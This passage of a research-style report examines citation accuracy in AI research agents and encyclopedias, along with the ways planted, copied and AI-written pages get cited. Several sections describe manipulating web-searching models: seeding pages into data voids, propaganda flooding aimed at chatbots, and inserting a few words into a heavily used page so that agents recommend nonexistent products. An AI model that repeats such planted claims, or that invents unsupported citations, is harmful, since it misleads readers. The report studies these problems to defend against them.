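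In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, 84.7% of the final report's errors came from the orchestrator. In about 30% of these, the orchestrator had added something its notes didn't support. In the rest, the sentence matched the notes, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the notes contained none.

The method somewhat overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors. Because the search starts at the end and stops at the first mistake, it attributes an error to the orchestrator whenever the orchestrator and an earlier component both got a sentence wrong. AI-Q's note-writing component made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, yet the method attributed only 14.8% of the final errors to it. Many of its bad notes probably never reached the report. The tracing software chose the same kind of error as people did for 76% of the 50 sentences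 that both classified.

The other two systems failed differently. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, mostly invented content, typically by attaching a precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Of the statements that needed a citation, 7.1% had a supporting one in TrajectoryKit's reports, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 58.7% in AI-Q's.

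The researchers tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of notes. In the other, they told it not to use uncited information. With each fix, the share of supported statements rose from about 64.5% to just under 70%. Each figure has a standard error of around four points, so the increases could be due to chance, but both changes are easy enough to be worth making anyway.

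A single model can also cause errors by writing a sentence from memory and then looking for a page to cite. According to Rao and colleagues, Wallat and colleagues found in 2024 that up to 57% of citations in retrieval-based answers were produced this way. If the sentence is correct and the page happens to support it, readers won't notice. Otherwise, the citation points to a relevant page that doesn't support the sentence.

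### Making the model quote

If a model must quote the passage it relies on, a reader can check the claim without opening the page. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in September on 14 models, some newer than those in the studies above. They asked 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave each model the same sections of official treatment guidelines, and told it to attach a word-for-word quote to each claim. A model judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported every part of the claim.

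| Model (results from September 2026) | Claims with an exact quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Quotes or other text the model read fully support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but too little. For example, it recommended that a pregnant patient take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote covered the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Only 2 of its 645 claims with quotes were entirely unsupported by them. Its sentences were longer than GPT-5.4's, so they contained more that needed support, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length.

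When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the rest of the guideline sections for the missing evidence, Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The same answers can therefore score very poorly or fairly well, depending on whether "support" means the quote alone or everything the model read. An encyclopedia's readers would care about both, since they can check a quote in seconds but would need much longer to search a guideline.

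Some failures changed the advice by turning "should" into "must" or by applying a recommendation for diabetic patients to everyone. These errors are more serious than quoting too little of the guideline, because reading the rest of it wouldn't fix them.

This was close to a best case, since the models didn't have to find the guidelines and the researchers based every question on them. The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims.

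### Do people do better?

People also cite works that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical writing. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In one minor error, a paper gave "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

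The references date from 1984 to 2022, so language models can explain almost none of these errors, and the rate didn't improve over that time. It also gives an AI author a reason to follow a claim to its origin. If it takes a trial's result from another paper's description, there is roughly a one in six chance that something is wrong before it has written a word. (The total does include papers that cited a review for another team's result, which Wikipedia's editors would often consider good practice.)

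*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,485 Wikipedia biographies. The researchers split sentences into single facts and had GPT-4o mini compare each one with the cited pages. The pages didn't support 26.5% of the facts. But the researchers could check only pages that anyone can open, so a fact could be counted as unsupported when it came from a book cited in the same sentence. Many cases were also hard to judge, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other when they labelled a sample by hand.

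| Who wrote the text | Study | What failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical authors | Baethge and Jergas, July 2025 | References that misrepresented the source or cited it second-hand | 16.9% |
| Wikipedia editors | Walden and colleagues, June 2025 | Single facts that the accessible pages didn't support | 26.5% |
| Ten search-connected models | Seo and colleagues, May 2026 | Citations that misrepresented the page | 30.6% |
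| Eleven leading models as research agents | Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | Claims that the cited page didn't clearly support | 23% to 61% |

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of medical statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

The AI systems mostly did worse, but we can't tell from the table by how much. A long sentence can fail a check in more ways than a single fact can, and the human checkers in the medical studies used different standards from the model judges. None of these studies had the same judge score human and AI articles on the same subjects. AI authors should still be compared with real encyclopedias, in which some citations also fail.

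The worst results come from chatbot text pasted into Wikipedia. Wiki Education, the nonprofit that trains new editors, ran 3,078 articles by its participants through an AI-writing detector, which flagged 178. Staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking those by hand. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports that only 7% of the flagged articles had fake sources, but more than two thirds contained claims that weren't in the cited source. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

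Staff didn't check a comparable set of human-written articles, and newcomers who paste in a chatbot's answer may be less careful than a company that builds an AI encyclopedia.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the problem persisted in mid-2026. When the detector flags text in a live article, staff now remove it and ask the participant to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may go back in, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

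## How do planted, copied and AI-written pages get cited?

A page can exist, cover the right subject and fully support the sentence that cites it, and still be worthless as evidence. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked the best hot dog eaters among technology reporters and put its own author first. Every detail was false, including the championship behind the ranking. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it, though Claude wasn't fooled. An encyclopedia article that cited this page for the ranking would pass every check in the previous section.

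Bad evidence reaches an AI author in three main ways. Someone plants a page for AI systems to find, websites copy one report until it looks like several independent reports, or other sites repeat an encyclopedia's statement and the encyclopedia then cites them as sources for it. AI-written pages make all three easier.

### Planted pages

The hot dog page had no competition. Researchers use the term *data void* for a subject on which a search finds few or no good pages. Whoever writes about such a subject first can determine what the search returns.

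In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids, planted one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. The rate was 42.3% for pages on sites that search engines had already indexed. The answers included a warning for only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, so roughly one answer in five repeated planted material without a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

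An AI encyclopedia will probably encounter data voids often, because its millions of articles include many on subjects that hardly anyone has written about.

### How often do assistants repeat propaganda?

The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing their own stories. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database. Some researchers concluded that its real audience was AI models and called the tactic *LLM grooming*.

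In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Other audits chose their questions differently. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions about a mix of widely debunked and obscure claims (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Miller, Perry and Devine asked five models about lurid stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group (*GEO for Geopolitics*). NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The Global Disinformation Index asked only about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

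| Audit | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2026 | Endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Failed to debunk the story clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, 2026 | Repeated a contested or false claim, with or without a warning | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |

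The figures in the last row are high partly because they include answers that repeated a claim to question it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. About 28% of Claude's answers and 57% of Mistral's therefore repeated the claim without challenging it.

Some of these results also come from weak or old models. OpenAI pointed out that Miller and colleagues had tested a model it never offered in ChatGPT and has since retired (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Miller and colleagues asked leading questions.

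Google complained to NPR that the test questions were rare and unlike normal use. NPR did find that chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. Google's objection is a fair defence of a search engine but a poor one of an encyclopedia, because readers often consult encyclopedias about rare subjects.

Chatbots may also have got worse because they answer more questions. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* relays NewsGuard's finding that chatbots spread false claims in response to 18% of its questions in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. They answered only 69% of the questions in 2024, so about 26% of their answers were false. At that rate, answering every question would have raised the total from 18% to 26%, so fewer refusals explain perhaps half of the rise. An encyclopedia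 can leave a claim out, which is less awkward than a chatbot refusing to answer.

### Flooding, or a lack of better pages?

Alyukov and colleagues blame the links to Pravda on data voids rather than grooming. Only 34 of their 416 answers contained such a link, and almost all of those responded to questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They argue that if flooding the web had worked, the links should also have appeared in answers about well-covered subjects.

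This is a good argument against the idea that volume alone can change a model's answers on every subject, but a weaker one against deliberate seeding, which works best in a data void. Guerra and colleagues needed only one page per subject. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without trying to.

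There is some evidence that propagandists target AI systems. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked unit, which describe 200,000 German web pages designed to influence the sources that AI tools use. The documents are evidence of what the unit wanted, but not of whether it succeeded.

Openly Russian sources may matter more than the covert network. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, examined 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine. About 18% cited sources owned by or tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. State-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. An AI author asks the second kind of question whenever it writes a sentence first and then searches for a page to support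 it.

### What catches a planted claim?

The most obvious remedy is a list of banned sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded the Pravda network and other sanctioned domains from its training data. This limits what the model can learn from such sites, but it doesn't affect what a search finds later.

GDI applied a list of 191 sites to the search itself, which cut the number of Claude's answers that drew on those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, which is too few to show a difference. The claims had probably spread to sites that weren't on the list.

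Looking for an independent record works better. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude reported the Russian claim but said it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or from groups that monitor the front line. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes, so an AI author that asks only once could print either.

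Searching for confirmation takes only a few extra queries. The bigger drawback of requiring it is that the author has to leave out whatever it can't confirm. A rule that every claim needs two independent sources would keep out the hot dog championship and the capture of Volnoye, but also nearly everything that happens at Tarnbridge's council meetings, which only the weekly newspaper covers. When a claim is harmless and its source has no motive to lie, naming the source in the text seems better than deleting the claim.

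### Pages written to be cited

Companies also try to get their pages into AI answers, usually without lying. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) is the business of making it more likely that AI systems find, cite or summarise a page. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell it. He told Euronews that these companies aren't waging information war for anyone, but that a hostile state could easily use their skills to do so.

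Honest optimisation can still harm an encyclopedia, because the best-presented page comes from whoever had the most to gain. The maker of Tarvexin, the fictional migraine drug, can pay to make its safety page easy for a model to find and quote. The systematic review probably has no budget for this, and its researchers have no reason to do it.

Research agents may be especially exposed. Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents* reports that Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov found agents often rely on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for an entire topic, however the user phrases the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages led agents to recommend products that don't exist. But relying on so few pages also makes defence easier, because a developer can watch them much more closely than the whole web.

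A weakness like this can shrink or grow quickly. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within days in August. The company that measured the drop suspects ChatGPT changed how it selects sources, but couldn't rule out a fault in its own data.

### One report, many pages

Claims can be copied widely without any intent to mislead. News agencies sell their stories for hundreds of newspapers to print, and many sites publish press releases unedited. If twenty sites print the announcement that nobody on Tarvexin had a liver injury, a search returns twenty pages that all rely on one company's claim. As described earlier, some models are more likely to accept a claim when it appears twice, so an AI author may mistake the announcement for a consensus.

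Copies of the same claim can look different. In December 2025, AmigoNews, an English-language site in a network of 13 fake news sites, reported that eight million people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. In May 2026, the Mandarin site of the Russian outlet Sputnik put the figure at more than a third of the population. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so both articles made the same claim. NewsGuard found that Copilot cited the first article and DeepSeek cited the second. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT about the petition, it responded that the numbers came from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

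Copying also gets articles past lists of banned sites. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, in answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German about Ukrainian war crimes. The link led to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted the article, so a filter that blocked RT's address would have let the article through.

A claim can appear in a more respectable source each time someone repeats it. DiResta describes this happening with Grokipedia's first article about her, which claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. By her account, the claim was false and came from a commentator named Mike Benz. The writer Michael Shellenberger then included it in 68 pages of written testimony to Congress, which put it into the congressional record. The record is good evidence of what a witness told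 Congress, but not that the witness was right. Grok also connected her team to Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which wasn't in the testimony. Grokipedia fixed the errors about two weeks after she reported them.

An AI system can check for copies by tracing each page back to its origin and counting the origins instead of the pages. Sometimes this takes a single step. When NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it credited the story to the magazine Le Point. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, which had never published the story. A search of Le Point's site should have raised doubts.

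Most chains take longer to follow. An article with 100 claims and two sources for each needs 200 traces. If each trace takes three more pages, the author has to read 600 pages on top of the 200 it cites. A program can reduce the reading by grouping near-identical texts, but a simple comparison misses translations and rewrites, and the Pravda sites translate on a large scale. Some pages give no source, so the trace ends without finding the origin. The next section covers how much weight to give the remaining origins.

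### The Brazilian aardvark

Wikipedia's best-known circular citation began as a joke. Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker in 2014:

1. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. He added that people also call it a "Brazilian aardvark". He had invented the name and cited nothing.
2. Nobody removed it, and other writers picked it up. The name appeared on hundreds of websites, in the Independent and the Daily Mail, and in a book from the University of Chicago.
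3. By 2014, Wikipedia's article had a footnote for the name, which led to a 2010 article in the Telegraph.

The footnote would pass most of the tests in this report. The Telegraph is a real newspaper with a good rating on Wikipedia's list, and its article did contain the name. An editor who wanted a second source could have found several, all of which seem to go back to Breves.

Comparing dates reveals the problem. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of every article, so anyone can look up when the name first appeared there. The Telegraph published its article two years after the sentence it supports was written, and Randall found no use of the name online before Breves's edit. The check takes one search of the article's history and one search for earlier uses. A program could do both for every cited sentence, although it would miss older uses in books that aren't online.

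A later date is only grounds for suspicion. If Tarnbridge's article had an unsourced population of 8,412 before the census office published the same number, the census would still be proper confirmation, because the office counted people instead of reading Wikipedia. The author has to find out how the later source knows. (Nicknames are an odd case, because enough people repeating "Brazilian aardvark" eventually makes it true that people use the name. A false population doesn't become true this way.)

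### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Grokipedia could produce the same loop on a larger scale, because chatbots now cite it and much of its text comes from Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) compared the meaning of 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and found an average similarity of 0.79, where identical texts score 1. Other web pages that rank for the same searches averaged about 0.61, so a shared subject alone doesn't explain the resemblance. If a chatbot cites both encyclopedias for a fact, both citations may trace back to the same Wikipedia editor.

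In early measurements by the marketing company Ahrefs, ChatGPT referred to Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, according to a Verge report quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*.

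These figures are closer than they look, because one is a share of answers and the other is a share of citations. If ChatGPT gives about 15 sources per answer, as Allaham and Diakopoulos found, 1.9% of answers is roughly 0.13% of citations. That is still at least six times Profound's estimate. The two firms probably used different sets of prompts, and neither set necessarily resembles what people ask.

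The AI citation totals in Section 1 come from Law's March 2026 count. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Grokipedia therefore got about 23 times as many AI citations per search visit as Wikipedia, so the people who would notice a mistake mostly aren't reading the pages that AI systems cite.

The rate has probably fallen since. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* describes a sharp drop in Grokipedia's Google rankings after a peak in January, and similar drops in its visibility in Google's AI tools and ChatGPT. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, reports that Grokipedia ranked in Google's top three for 25,172 searches at its peak and 7,103 in April.

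An AI author could break this loop by applying Wikipedia's rule against citing itself to every encyclopedia, including Grokipedia. It would instead follow the encyclopedia's footnote to the source, which means reading only one more page per claim. If the footnote leads to another encyclopedia or a chatbot's answer, the author can drop the claim or search again.

### Pages written by AI

AI-written pages already make up a noticeable share of what search tools return. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. These estimates are more than a year old and rely on detection software, so the true figures could now be quite different.

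Models may also select AI-written pages more often. In 2024, Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite passages by people without changing the meaning, and found that search systems built on neural networks tended to rank the rewritten versions higher. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choosing between two descriptions of the same product or research paper picked the AI-written one more often than people did. If this holds for today's search tools, an AI summary of Tarnbridge's census release could outrank the release, and the author would cite the summary instead.

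Labels and detectors help only when publishers are honest or careless. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined articles from an AI-driven influence campaign and found 115 cases in which the model's feedback to its user was left in the published text. In others, the model introduced itself as an expert with more than 30 years of experience. A publisher can find and delete all of this by reading each article once before posting it.

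Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not establish whether a page is reliable. It would clear the hot dog page because a person wrote it, and it would flag a press release about a sound census count if the census office had used a model to draft it. A flag is still a useful reason to check a page more closely, as CNET's error-ridden AI articles show.

Running a detector on a page takes almost no effort, while finding out what the page drew on may take several more searches. But tracing the page's sources can settle whether to use its claim. If an AI-written page about Tarnbridge links to the census table, the author can read the table and cite it. If the page gives 12,000 and no source, the author can't tell whether it came from the property firm, another AI-written page or nowhere, and shouldn't print the number without finding it somewhere else.

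## How should an AI author weigh sources against each other?

An AI author that has traced its pages back to their original sources still has to decide which source to believe. Suppose it wants to know whether an old mill in the invented town of Tarnbridge is legally protected. The mill is protected according to four travel websites, but not according to the national heritage registry. The author knows from past checks that travel sites get this kind of fact right 70% of the time and the registry 95% of the time. It has no other reason to favour either answer.

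### Four websites and a registry

A site that is right 70% of the time is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to call the mill protected when it is as when it isn't. If the four sites are independent, the author can multiply their ratios, which gives 2.33⁴, or about 29.6. The registry favours the opposite answer by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds are therefore 29.6 to 19 that the mill is protected, a probability of about 61%.

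Now suppose all four sites copied one tourist leaflet, which is also right 70% of the time. They then count as a single source. The odds that the mill is protected become 2.33 to 19, so the probability that it is unprotected is about 89%.

| Independent origins behind the four websites | Probability that the registry is right |
|---|---|
| 4 | 39% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 89% |

The author will rarely know for certain whether the sites copied, but even a slight suspicion matters. Four independent sites would all be wrong only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the time, while a leaflet with four copies is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that all four sites were copies, and otherwise they were independent. The chance that all four call the mill protected is then:

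- 0.9 × 0.7⁴ + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.286 if the mill is protected;
- 0.9 × 0.3⁴ + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.037 if it isn't.

The websites' evidence now favors their claim by 7.7 to 1 instead of 29.6 to 1, so the registry has a 71% chance of being right. The websites are more likely to be right only if the chance of copying is below about 1.7%, and anyone who has read many travel websites would estimate a higher chance than that.

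*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a simulation of the same problem. A program that treated 16 reports as independent was overconfident when they shared an origin. Its overconfidence shrank as the number of origins rose and disappeared when every report had its own.

The calculation requires a reliability figure for each source, such as the 70% and the 95%, but in practice AI authors don't have these figures. Developers have tried to get them, or rough substitutes, from fixed lists, agreement between sources, labels that a model learns to use, and what others have written about a source.

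### Fixed lists

A fixed list sorts sites into allowed, discouraged and barred, like the one Wikipedia's editors keep. How well it works depends largely on whether software enforces it or the model only reads it.

The University of Iceland runs a service that answers questions about the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, run before Iceland's 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks, in which a Gemini model answered 287 questions in two setups. In one, it could use only about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved. In the other, it could search the whole web, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and avoid blogs and partisan outlets.

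Five reviewers with a background in European affairs checked many of the answers. They flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually as untrustworthy. They flagged a source in only 6% of the answers from the approved articles, always as outdated, but that was the only complaint the review form allowed for those articles.

Limiting answers to a strict list of approved articles gave better sources but left about half the questions unanswered. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and reviewers judged that answers based on them addressed the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web answers. Among the answers that did address the question, reviewers considered 87% of those based on the approved articles publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of web answers, though the approved articles may have covered the easier questions.

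In a separate experiment, putting a list of trusted sites in the model's instructions raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. This share measures how closely the model followed the list, not the quality of its sources, since a site that isn't on the list may still be good. A developer who wants a model to stick to a list should build it into the search tool.

A list of whole sites would also work badly for the Icelandic news portal Vísir. Reviewers flagged it eight times, and every complaint about trustworthiness concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public, not the newsroom's reporting.

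A gentler kind of list changes the ranking of search results. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its source type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A journal article with a similarity of 0.5 then scores 0.475 and ranks above a blog post with a similarity of 0.8, which scores 0.40. That is desirable if both contain the answer, but the weights can also rank a journal article that barely touches on the question above a blog post that answers it.

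In their test, with 120 health documents and ten queries, the weights raised the average number of relevant documents in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. They were much less effective against ten planted documents containing false medical claims, which took up an average of 1.6 of the top five places before weighting and 1.4 after, even though they were correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. Planted documents with false labels were harder to keep out. Ten queries are too few for precise figures, but anyone who relies on source types has to verify them, because a propagandist can label a blog as a journal.

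Einarsson and colleagues warn that the list concentrates editorial power in whoever writes and maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. It is about as awkward for an AI company whose list determines which sources millions of articles may cite.

### Reliability from agreement

A program can estimate reliability without a list by checking which sources tend to agree with the rest. The usual method is a loop:

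1. Give every source the same starting reliability.
2. For each question, guess the true answer by a vote in which more reliable sources count for more.
3. Score each source by how often it matches those guesses.
4. Vote again with the new scores, and repeat until they stop changing.

The largest attempt came from Google. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (*Knowledge-Based Trust*, 2015) used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, such as Barack Obama's nationality, to score the reliability of 5.6 million websites. Each website started with a score of 0.8. The software often misread pages, so they also estimated how likely each page was to contain the extracted fact, to avoid marking down accurate websites for the software's mistakes.

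Of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, 85 passed a check by hand. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial. One site about Hindi films, for example, mostly stated that the films were in Hindi. None of the 15 failed because its facts were wrong.

The method could find good sources that few people know, which is an advantage over a list like Wikipedia's. Only 20 of the 85 sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of importance. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. However, the software found enough facts to score only about a fifth of the 26 million websites, and the loop has nothing to compare when a small newspaper reports what nobody else does.

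Copying can cause the program to score inaccurate sources above accurate ones. Suppose five sources answer ten yes-or-no questions about buildings in Tarnbridge. The registry and the local newspaper each do their own research and get all ten right. Three travel sites copy a leaflet that gets four wrong. All five sources agree on six questions, and on the other four the leaflet's answers get three votes to two. The program therefore gives the travel sites ten out of ten and the registry and newspaper six. The travel sites then have even more weight in the next round, so repeating the loop only increases the program's confidence in the leaflet's mistakes. Dong and colleagues knew that websites copy one another, but detecting this among billions of pages remained an unsolved problem.

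Two careful sources will often agree on the truth but seldom make the same error, so the program could try to fix the problem by looking for shared mistakes. That requires identifying which answers are wrong, and in this example the program treats the registry's answers as the wrong ones.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows the reversal in an experiment that uses AI agents as sources instead of websites. Thirteen agents answered 160 multiple-choice exam questions. Six of them ran on the same model, Llama 3.2, and were right less than half the time. A simple majority vote answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. Dawid–Skene, a classic version of the loop, answered 50.0% correctly and rated the Llama agents as the most reliable. Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote when the agents were simulated and independent, so the shared model caused the failure.

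Berti-Equille then gave each agent in a group of *k* related agents a weight of 1/*k*, so that the group had about one vote. This raised accuracy to 71.6%. The program could identify the groups from the agents' underlying models, or from how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong. Neither method requires the program to know the truth first, as looking for shared mistakes would.

But the discount can also throw away good evidence. Berti-Equille repeated the exam test with many selections of agents. The discount beat a majority vote in 98% of random selections when the largest related group was weaker than the other agents, but lost to it in 84% when that group was the most accurate. None of the statistics she tried could distinguish the two situations without known answers.

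The mill calculation suggests why. It gives a group of copies the full weight of the source they copied, so ten copies of the registry would still be worth 19 to 1. Counting a group as one vote does harm when that vote gets no more weight than any other, and setting its weight requires some outside knowledge of which sources are usually right.

Even a little of this knowledge helps a lot. On three of Berti-Equille's four tests, picking the single agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers beat every method of combining agents. An encyclopedia's developers could similarly check the travel sites against 20 buildings whose status someone has verified. The estimate would be rough, since a site that is right 70% of the time would typically get 12 to 16 of them right, but it would usually be enough to tell the site from a registry that gets 19. The developers would have to repeat the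 check for other kinds of claim.

### Giving the model scores and labels

Developers can also build reliability scores into retrieval-augmented generation, where a model writes from search results. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that iteratively estimates each source's reliability. It then answers the question from each source separately and chooses among the answers by a vote weighted by reliability.

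The estimates were close for three real sources. The system used news articles to judge that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, where human fact-checkers had found 16.5%. The corresponding figures were 53.9% and 60.6% for another politician, and 66.0% and 73.8% for a breaking-news account on X. However, the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, which had already checked them, and the search may have found reports of those checks. The news account's recent posts had less coverage, and the system judged only about 80% of them correctly. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are harder because they also get less coverage.

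The system doesn't need to consult every source. With 1,000 simulated sources, using all of them gave 78.0% correct answers. Using only the four most reliable sources with relevant information gave 76.8%, and the model processed 99.1% less text.

Its voting weights are only approximate, though. For a yes-or-no question, a source with reliability *w* gets a weight of 2*w* − 1, which is 0.4 for a travel site and 0.9 for the registry. Three independent travel sites would outvote the registry by 1.2 to 0.9, even though the registry has a 60% chance of being right. A weight of ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)) reproduces the full calculation. It gives a travel site 0.85 and the registry 2.94, so the registry counts for about three and a half travel sites.

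In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each document's credibility as high, medium or low and trained models to take the label into account. In one test, models answered quiz questions about the news using articles, three quarters of which were fake. Llama 2 13B got 20.4% right without labels, 22.7% with labels, and 48.3% with labels after being trained to use them. Adding labels lowered the score of the larger Llama 2 70B, which they didn't train, from 43.0% to 27.9%.

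Every fake article in this test had a low rating and every genuine one a high rating, so the test shows that a model can learn to follow labels, but not that anyone can produce accurate ones. The models were trained on examples that rated documents only by their relevance to the question, yet they also followed labels about source reliability. They had apparently learned to follow a label whatever it measured, which would be dangerous if the label were wrong. Pan and colleagues also found that keeping poorly rated documents with a label worked better than discarding them, because filtering by imperfect ratings can remove useful documents.

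Later work tries to produce the labels automatically. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rates a document as more credible when its meaning is closer to that of the other documents, so several copies of the same leaflet would presumably all score highly. *ConflictScore* (2026) has a model judge how trustworthy each document is before it rewrites its answers. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised the score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

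Some researchers think source labels shouldn't affect the verdict at all. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a test that changed the source labels on 1,584 claims to see whether fact-checking agents changed their verdicts. The agents relied on the labels, and ordinary training made one model rely on them more, even though its rewards didn't depend on sources.

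Whether this is a fault depends on what else the document contains. If a blog post reproduces the registry's entry and links to it, the author can check the entry, and it should hardly matter that the source is a blog. If the post only asserts that the mill is protected, the author has little besides the source by which to judge the claim.

### What others have written about a source

*ReadProbe* (2023) recounts how the researchers Wineburg and McGrew watched students, historians and professional fact-checkers judge websites. The fact-checkers quickly left an unfamiliar page and opened new tabs to see what others had written about it, a practice called *lateral reading*. They reached more accurate judgments than the other two groups, in less time.

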